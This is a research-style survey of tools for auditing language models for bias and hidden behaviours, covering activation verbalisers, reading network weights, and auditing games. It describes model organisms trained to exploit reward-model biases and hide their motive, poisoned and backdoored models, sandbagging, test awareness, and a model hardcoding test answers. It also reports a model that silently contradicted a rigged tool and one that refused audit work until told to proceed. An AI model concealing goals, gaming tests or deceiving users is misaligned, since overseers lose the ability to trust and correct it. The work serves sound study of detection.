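Without preparation, the verbaliser produces nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. The main training then repeats four steps:

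1. The original model processes a text, and the software saves the activation at one token, scaled to length 1.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of that activation.
3. The reconstructor builds an activation from each description without access to the original.
4. The software rewards descriptions that lead to a small squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. It adjusts the verbaliser to make such descriptions more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to shorten the distance.

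Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor builds (0.8, 0.6) from one description and (1, 0) from another, the squared distances are 0.08 and 0.80, so the first description gets the higher reward. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. The rebuilt activations explained between 0.3 and 0.4 of the variation after the preparation, and this share then rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

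This reward does not depend on whether a description is true. Suppose the activation comes from a landlord threatening a tenant, and the verbaliser writes about a king threatening a minister. If the reconstructor has learned to build the right activation from that sentence, the reward is as high as for an accurate one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training therefore rewards identifying an activation, which a text can do without describing it, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results from a similar system that fit this argument. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

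The two copies could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the sentence about the king would also pass the translation test.

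### Impressions of users and signs of test awareness

The descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by all five of the researchers' tests, and they mentioned user traits that the conversation implied, such as gender or occupation. Some gains were small, such as the rise in Claude Opus 4.6's score from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full text would probably score well too, so these tests don't show that the method is needed.

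A case from the development of Opus 4.6 is more persuasive. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five of these conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they referred to the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but when the researchers changed this to champagne, the model still replied in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The descriptions revealed an unwarranted assumption about a user's background and helped to trace it to its source, as an auditor of bias would hope.

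The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without mentioning it. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each conversation and counted the conversation as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the headline results:

| Conversations | Share with a description that mentions a test |
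|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real conversations on Claude's website | under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

These figures could partly reflect the verbaliser recognising the benchmarks from traces of the prompt, since it is a copy of Opus 4.6 and some of its descriptions named the benchmark. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged in all 11 tests where this was tried, but the same would happen if the verbaliser were relying on traces of the prompt. Steering is a better check because the prompts stay the same. Pushing activations towards a direction for "being tested" raised the readings in all six tests, and pushing the other way lowered them. The readings therefore respond to such a signal when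 it is present, but this doesn't show how often it is present in ordinary runs.

The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail test, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model did in its own writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only for comparisons. Comparing models that take the word association test with and without step-by-step reasoning could show whether the less biased scores come from recognising the test.

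### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

For a harder test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately misaligned in earlier work. Its training text included fabricated documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's outputs during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind the odd behaviours.

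Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described as a known reward-model bias in the autoencoder's output. The descriptions helped auditors explain odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number they found.

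It is less clear that the auditors were reading the motive from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the fabricated documents. An activation about chocolate might have been enough for the verbaliser to produce the motive from its own weights. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to discover the secret, but it matters for any claim about what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe. The results also depended on the choice of layer, as an autoencoder trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

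### Descriptions that guess or invent

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalisers mostly guess. They studied two earlier methods, one of which used training data that later went into activation oracles. On factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, the trained verbaliser for Llama 3.1 8B and an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text both averaged 64%. A good score on such questions is therefore not evidence that the activations helped.

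The researchers then trained a model on biographies of fictional people who were absent from the verbaliser's training data. When the biographies fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and to zero when they made up both names and details. The 72% accuracy therefore came from stereotypes about names rather than from what the model had learned about each person.

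The stereotypes could still have been in the activations, because the model and the verbaliser started from the same version of Llama. The reverse experiment avoids this ambiguity. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on details about the made-up people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. The verbaliser still produced the right details 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the topic, and it can only have got them from its own training.

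A stereotype in a description may come from the verbaliser rather than the model being audited, which is a serious problem for audits of bias. An auditor could check by using the same verbaliser to describe activations from two models known to differ in the stereotype. If the descriptions don't differ, they are not evidence about either model.

Natural language autoencoders also invent details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One language model answers questions about the original text using only an autoencoder's description, and another checks each claim in the description against the text.

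| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Claims the text contradicted or did not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

When a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an autoencoder of the same kind produced three different names, all wrong. The last column may overstate the problem, because a claim can correctly describe what the model was representing and still lack support in the text. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own versions on three models, unsupported claims became more common as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in theirs stayed roughly constant. They also found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims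 repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

A description can be full of errors and still contain something useful. Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of closely matched texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A verbaliser that recognised only the topic would describe both the same way. By their measure, the right description made the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as probable as the description of the matched text did. The verbalisers therefore got more than the topic from the activations, although all of that information could have come from the input text.

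*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the best reply to that remaining objection. After removing texts that gave the answer away, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to work out a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and a book's period. Qwen received either the text or descriptions of its activations while processing the text. Across 32 wordings of the questions, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions. These seem to have revealed things that Qwen had inferred about an author but couldn't report when asked.

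Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a sufficiently capable reader could still infer the information from the text. The verbaliser may also have learned to make such inferences itself, because its training began with summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than Qwen. Running the same test with a verbaliser that had only the preparatory training would help separate these explanations.

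Bazzani and Mossing also tested for deception. They gave Qwen clerical tasks it could not complete, and kept the cases in which it made up the missing information without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases like "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions of honest passages suggested fabrication. However, the detection rate varied so much between training runs that they did not use it to compare versions of the method.

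Having a language model reward accurate claims during a short final stage of training reduced false ones. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, which also avoids errors but gives an auditor less information.

### Predicting what would change an answer

If a description explains why a model did something, it should help predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on unexpected behaviours in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a short function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

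An AI predictor judged which edits to a prompt would change a behaviour. It was no more accurate with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder than with the conversation alone. This held for both models studied and all three families of predictor. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

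Most questions about bias are counterfactual. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model would have given different advice if the user had been a man. Karvonen and colleagues studied fairly simple behaviours and suggest that more sophisticated ones may have clearer representations. Even so, they recommend treating causal claims from tools that translate activations into words as only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

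Natural language autoencoders let researchers change a model's activation by editing a description of it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description of its activation to be about a mouse. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. An auditor could similarly change "woman" to "man" in a description and see whether the model's advice changes, provided the steering alters the activation no more than a real change of user would.

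### What one conversation can reveal

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a rent increase, and the chatbot advises her to accept it. If the verbaliser's descriptions at several tokens mention a young woman who is unlikely to argue, an auditor has good reason to investigate bias. But the auditor doesn't know whether this impression came from the model or the verbaliser, or whether it affected the advice. The auditor could ask another model to guess the user's traits from the text alone, then send the chatbot the same question from a man.

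The timing of a description also matters for detecting manipulation. In one test, Opus 4.6 gave the user a different answer from the one a rigged tool had returned, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Likewise, a description of guilt-tripping that appears after a chatbot has written a guilt-tripping sentence may just describe that sentence. It would be better evidence of a plan if it appeared before the sentence.

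A model can also use information that these tools don't show. In one Jacobian lens experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage set in the past. The model used the past tense correctly, but "past" didn't appear on the lens until they asked when the events took place. A stereotype that works as automatically as grammar might affect an answer without appearing on the lens.

Even a perfect translation would cover only the activations that someone had collected, whereas the weights determine how the model would respond to every possible input. A conversation about rent may not activate what the model has learned about nurses, mortgages or African American English. Natural language autoencoders also generate up to about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore have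 to choose which conversations to run and which tokens to examine, so they can miss an unexpected prejudice, just as they can when testing behaviour.

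## Reading the weights without running the model

Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture determine its response to every input. An auditor could therefore in principle find a prejudice in the weights that no test had triggered. In practice, weights are harder to read than activations. Auditors can compare the activations that "nurse" and "engineer" produce, but a weight isn't tied to a particular input that would help them work out what it does.

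### Numbers with and without labels

Suppose a small network scores job applications. One input, a, is 1 if the applicant has a woman's name, and another, b, is 1 if the applicant has a gap in employment. Otherwise they are 0. The network computes

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

score = 5 − 2h

The network gives women with a gap a score of 3 and everyone else a score of 5, so it penalises gaps only in women. Anyone who knows what a and b stand for can work this out without scoring any applications.

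Now suppose a and b are two of the thousands of numbers in the residual stream halfway through a language model. From the same weights, an auditor can tell only that two unknown quantities together lower a third. To learn what a and b represent, the auditor would have to trace them back through the earlier layers to the tokens, or run the model and see which texts make them large. A unit's position doesn't help either, because units in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any output. A layer of 32 units has about 10³⁵ such equivalent arrangements.

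### Naming games from raw numbers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out what small networks do by reading their weights. The MIT team trained four networks to play simple versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They gave Astra each network's 17,253 weights as text, with no tools and no list of candidate games, and it named all four games. It also identified the shapes that three image-generating networks draw.

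They call reading, writing and editing weights in this way "weight-space programming". In their most striking result, editing 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra wrote Python code for this task and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering. The result is therefore not evidence that Astra can understand a language model from its raw numbers.

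A test of sycophancy is more relevant to auditing. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two versions of Gemma 3 270M, one of which they had trained to agree with users. Astra failed all four attempts to pick the sycophantic one when it had the weights and Python but did not run the models. When it could also see which words the models attended to in prompts Astra wrote, it picked correctly for all three pairs.

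Neither score is far from what guessing would produce. Coin tosses would give four wrong answers out of four 6% of the time, and three right answers out of three 12.5% of the time. The difference between the two scores is somewhat stronger evidence. If the attention tool made no difference, all three right answers out of the seven would fall in the tool condition about 3% of the time (1 in 35). That tool requires running the model, so the successes came from activations as well as weights.

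### Layout without mechanics

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated and extended the work over three days. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so they had not simply guessed from the prompt. This control matters because a model can answer confidently even when the weights are shuffled. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly named 11 of 28 real networks and 4 of 14 shuffled ones, and it answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

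The games are easier to recognise than one might expect from 17,253 unlabelled numbers. Each network takes a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, and the prompt states what each channel represents, such as the player or the obstacles. The first layer has 32 units, so 500 × 32 = 16,000 of the weights, or 93%, connect directly to a labelled square. During training, squares where nothing ever appears keep their small initial weights, while the others change. The first layer therefore contains a rough map of the game. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) draws this map as a heatmap with three lines of code, and a person can spot Pac-Man's maze in it.

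Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to see whether Astra could read more than the map. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing "do nothing". Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. For an earlier network that used only six holes, it found exactly those six. But its descriptions wrongly said that the player collects moles by stepping on them and should avoid "do nothing".

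In another game, the player never leaves the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. In one of three runs, the shooting was inferred from the strong weights on two actions that seemed to have no use. In the other two, the targets were described as things to catch. Reading a hiring network's weights in a similar way might show that it has large weights on gender, but not whether it favours men, favours women, or uses gender only to choose pronouns.

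Reading the weights worked much better on networks that Astra had written. Astra built a Breakout player by setting only 815 of 20,486 weights, many of them so large that the units worked as on/off switches. Astra and Claude independently translated this network into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The predictions were excellent, but the network was already a compiled program. Ordinary training sets nearly all the weights and doesn't divide the work into neat rules.

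### Finding a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million weights each. They had poisoned one so that a particular keyword would make it produce gibberish. Astra had to pick the poisoned model by reading the files, without running any code.

It was right in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from extra training at the end. With two models to choose from, the probability of getting at least 7 of 10 by guessing is

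(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 176 / 1,024 = 17%

Here 120, 45, 10 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get exactly 7, 8, 9 and 10 right. The researchers acknowledge that a result this good would not be unusual by luck. The probability of getting all 10 right by luck is 0.1%.

A harder test used adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two adapters gave Qwen3.5-0.8B harmless personas, such as a gloomy assistant, and two made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would get 16 right on average, and 23 or more about 1% of the time.

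These calculations treat every run as an independent coin toss, which makes the results look stronger than they are. Two harmless and two malicious adapters make only four different pairs. If Astra applied the same rule to a pair each time, even an irrelevant one, its answers for that pair would be all right or all wrong. It would get all four pairs right by luck 6% of the time. The 10 correct runs also seem to involve a single pair of models, so they are stronger evidence that Astra's choice was consistent than that it would work on other models.

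Astra's reasons provide better support for the 10 of 10 result. In every run, it found that some rare tokens had trained vectors in the poisoned model but apparently untrained ones in the clean model. The poison did cause this difference, because the gibberish used the whole vocabulary. But Astra misidentified these tokens as the trigger. For the model poisoned at the end, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that training had taught the model to stop writing early.

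In another 64 runs, Astra had to tell a harmless adapter from one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. It did no better than chance. It did not find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of the audits.

### Sycophancy in a second replication

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the MIT experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and got a different result on sycophancy. Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six runs, using only the weights and Python code.

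Kundu's models answered multiple-choice questions after the user suggested an answer. Claude multiplied each attention head's weights by the table that links tokens to vectors, to calculate how strongly the head copies letters like "A" or "B". In one model of each pair, the later heads copied answer letters far more strongly. Claude took this as a sign that the model repeats the user's choice, but noted that an honest model also has to answer with a letter.

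The six runs covered only three pairs of models, and guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Kundu also checked where the models' attention went on 200 new prompts. All six heads that Claude had named with the help of an attention tool attended to the user's suggestion much more in the sycophantic model. None of the six it had named from the weights alone did. The location of the sycophancy is still unconfirmed, because the check measured attention, whereas Claude's claim was about copying, and Kundu did not test that claim by switching the heads off.

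A successful edit is only limited evidence about which weights caused a behaviour, because an edit can fix the behaviour without identifying them. In the MIT work, Astra repaired a network that drives a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in every test. Claude made similar repairs in Kundu's replication, but nine of the ten edits disconnected the trained units and installed a controller that Claude knew from memory.

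### Familiar answers to unfamiliar networks

When the weights don't settle a question, the person or model reading them may fall back on the most common answer. Kundu removed the layers that connect three small language models to their characters and asked Claude which language each had learned. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had learned Python code and another Japanese in Roman letters. Its answers in all 15 runs also correctly included the head that copies earlier text. Multiplying matrices can reveal a general mechanism like copying without showing the content a model produces with it, and social bias depends on that content.

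In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of image classifiers, about 125,000 in each, without tools. It recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal pictures. Ahmed then reordered the outputs without changing what the network had learned. Claude still found that four outputs belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, so it mislabelled "automobile" and "truck" as "deer" and "horse". It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

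Another network sorted satellite photographs into types of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude was 70% confident that it classified photographs of animals. Claude correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured one output, but called that output "frog" when it was "trees".

Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, and 125,000 weights are hard to trace by hand. Even so, the frog example suggests how an audit of bias could go wrong. An AI auditor might find a real group of connections in a hiring model but label it with the prejudice it expects from its own training. Verbalisers have the same weakness when they describe activations. Auditors can check for it with little effort by rearranging the outputs, as Ahmed did.

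### Access to weights and ability to compute

When an AI auditor is given both code and weights, it is hard to know which helped. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two by training small networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. They planted a known relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6.

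Given only the weights as text, Astra recovered the relationship in 12 of 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but in only 4 of 6 on networks of 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool gave it the network's predictions but not the weights.

The most relevant test for bias used a network trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. The network's log-odds of death for this group were 1.60 too low, so it would predict a risk of about 17% for a patient whose actual risk was 50%. With the calculation tool, Astra found the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. On an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm, in a run where it had the weights.

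Astra estimated the separate effect of each characteristic, added these effects up, and looked for patients whose predicted risk differed from the total. Liu and Yang wrote a script to do something similar, and it found the same group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70. The script had an advantage because Liu and Yang knew what kind of group to search for.

Without the tool, Astra initially declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair networks, often on the grounds that a distortion is undefined until someone states what the risk should be. That is correct, and it applies to any audit of bias. The refusals stopped when Astra was told to choose a reasonable standard and proceed.

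In the study, computation mattered more than access to the weights, but this probably depends on the networks having so few inputs. The network in the bias test had nine yes-or-no inputs, which allow only 512 combinations, plus age and one laboratory value, so a computer can test it thoroughly. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, so querying alone could easily miss a rare trigger.

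*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could use code and run each network up to 50 times. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 514 of the 742 (69%) in which the answer depended on how a network behaved on real data that Astra couldn't see. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved networks trained on data. A later version, Astra 6.2, did much better on a sample of the hardest problems, so these limits may not last. But questions about bias usually depend on unseen data too, because the answer depends on the applications or conversations the model will receive.

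### Scores on the four tests

| Study and task | Detection | Meaning | Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues, games | yes | game named | not tested | not tested |
| Takehi and colleagues, sycophancy from weights | no | no | not tested | no |
| Goworek and colleagues, new games | yes | layout, few mechanics | not tested | poor |
| Goworek and colleagues, networks written by AI | yes | yes | not tested | yes |
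| Goworek and colleagues, poisoned models and adapters | sometimes | no | not tested | no |
| Kundu, sycophancy from weights | yes, in three pairs | partly | not tested | which model, not when |
| Ahmed, image classifiers | yes | often wrong | not tested | not tested |
| Liu and Yang, clinical networks with code | yes | yes | inputs only | yes |

The last row is marked "inputs only" because Astra could find which patient characteristics changed a prediction, but the study did not show which weights were responsible. Its repairs of the biased network mostly added a correction for the affected group.

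### The distance to a frontier model

Large language models can have billions or trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025). A model with a trillion weights would be about 58 million times the size of the game networks and 5,000 times the size of the poisoned language models.

Reading all of a language model's weights as text is impractical. In Kundu's most compact format, each weight took about 2.6 tokens. A game network would fit into roughly 45,000 tokens, but a model with 190 million weights would need about 500 million, and one with a trillion weights would need 2.6 trillion. When Goworek and colleagues gave the poisoning task to a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, its longest runs read about 10 million tokens, enough to cover at most 2% of the weights. It still picked the right model in 23 of 28 completed runs when the poison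 was present throughout training, so a small sample can be enough to find an obvious trace.

Auditors of a large model would need code to choose and combine the weights, as Claude did with the attention heads. The existing tests are also easier than a search for absorbed prejudice. Kundu and Goworek and colleagues gave the AI auditor two models and told it that one was faulty. An auditor looking for a stereotype has no clean model for comparison, because every large language model learned from human text. A fairer test would use pairs of small models, with one in each pair trained on more stereotyped text than the other.

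### Behaviours designed to be undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some deliberately planted behaviours cannot be found in any feasible amount of time, even with full access to the weights.

This result concerns someone who designs the weights to hide a behaviour, so it does not settle whether auditors can find biases that a model absorbed from text. Ordinary training adjusts weights to predict text and does not reward the model for hiding a link between nurses and women. A common stereotype also affects responses to ordinary inputs, so behavioural tests can find it, whereas a planted backdoor can stay inactive until a secret trigger appears in the input.

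A bias can be hard to find even if nobody designed it. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection* makes the same distinction between trained and adversarially designed weights, but its title indicates that learned behaviours can also be hard to detect. It notes that finding the input that produces a network's highest output is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Networks trained on real text may be easier than the worst case, but only experiments on such networks can show how much easier. A developer who wanted to conceal a prejudice could also plant it deliberately, and the cryptographic limit might then apply.

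## Testing auditors on models with planted behaviours

When an auditor reports a hidden bias in a commercial model, there is no known list of its biases to check the report against, and her tools may have led her to a bias the model doesn't have. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and score their findings. They can estimate how much internal access helps by comparing auditors who can use the model's activations with auditors who can't.

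### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this design into a game for human teams. Their model was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that put chocolate in recipes to exploit supposed biases in reward models and had learned to hide its motive. The teams had different levels of access to the model (Liu and Yang, 2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*). Three of the four found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). Their evidence included features from sparse autoencoders (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*).

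Four teams and one model are too few to measure the value of each kind of access, because a team may also succeed through skill or luck. People also can't repeat a game once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes similar limits in a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests. That game had ten models and one team of auditors, and black-box access was not enough for the team. Taylor and colleagues add that a technique that works once researchers know which models are deliberately underperforming might not have helped before they knew.

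### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit any number of times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several involve influence over people, such as flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, and steering conversations towards emotional attachment. Another is a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, but none of the 14 is a prejudice against a social group.

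The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the assistant had shown it. Because many of these models readily confessed when asked, the researchers then trained them to conceal the behaviour, using two methods. The milder method trained the models to imitate conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching and two of concealing produced 56 models.

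The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Successful runs |
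|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, many prompts at once | no | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, many prompts at once | no | 53.2% |
| Auditor dictates the start of replies, many prompts at once | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it succeeded in only 34.5 to 35.0% of runs with the same three techniques, no better than with ordinary chat.

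The five white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, steering towards honesty and steering towards confession. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same concealment. With the stronger concealment, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained models. Activation oracles and steering towards confession worked best, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

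The 58.0% average for continuing raw text combines a success rate of about 85% on the document-trained models with an implied rate of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. The second figure is below the 35.5% that ordinary chat achieved across the whole suite. The tool probably did so well on the document-trained models because it made them write text like their training documents, which described the hidden behaviour outright. A model that learned a stereotype from ordinary writing would not have been trained on such descriptions.

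The scoring is also generous, since a run can count as successful even if it makes nine wrong guesses. An agent that listed ten common chatbot faults without exchanging any messages would sometimes be right about flattery or deference, so it would be a useful baseline for the 35.5%.

### From evidence to a correct diagnosis

Some tools produced evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

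In two thirds of the runs where plain text continuation was available, the agent never tried it, even though it was a good tool. When the agent could dictate the start of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. The summaries of test conversations helped the agent find deference to users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made it less likely to find the behaviour about animal welfare (37 runs, down from 60). Agents that read the summaries sent the target about a third as many messages as agents without them.

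In other cases the agent had relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote code that passed a programming problem's tests by hardcoding the expected answers. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Recognising that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue, so a researcher who already knows what is hidden will tend to overrate a tool.

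A clue can also determine whether the agent finds the planted behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. In the document-trained version with milder concealment, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features about regulation and government, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent find this. When the target had to write the user's messages, however, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

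These results depend on the agent as well as the tools. Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence.

### Planted biases in medical decisions

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted the kind of bias AuditBench lacks. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The training examples contained only the chosen answers, so any reasoning the models wrote when asked to think step by step came from what Llama already knew. They kept the 163 models that showed their bias strongly enough and mostly when the patient had the relevant trait.

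The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, saw ten of a model's answers. It then had 15 turns to question the model, and in some conditions it could also use honesty steering, the Jacobian lens or sparse autoencoder features. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model that gave the biased answer openly used the bias in its written reasoning.

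| Planted bias | Models | Reasoning that used the bias | Difficulty for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and dosage | 61 | 79% | easiest |
| Gender and diagnosis | 59 | 44% | intermediate |
| Age and treatment | 43 | 9% | hardest |

Models that revealed their bias more often in their reasoning were easier to audit from their outputs, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Much of this correlation may reflect differences between the three biases, which are too few to establish a general rule. The pattern is still plausible, and it suggests that auditors who rely on written reasoning may miss biases that models don't reveal there. The age bias resembles the bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study, which nobody had planted and which never appeared in Claude's written reasoning in the cases they examined.

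All three internal tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 points, so the tools were most useful for the bias that already showed in the models' text. In one race audit, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the auditor correctly reported underdosing. Without the lens, the auditor had reported only unsound deviations from standard care. But the model had also written that genetic differences might affect the metabolism of a patient from Asia, so a more attentive auditor could have found the bias without the lens.

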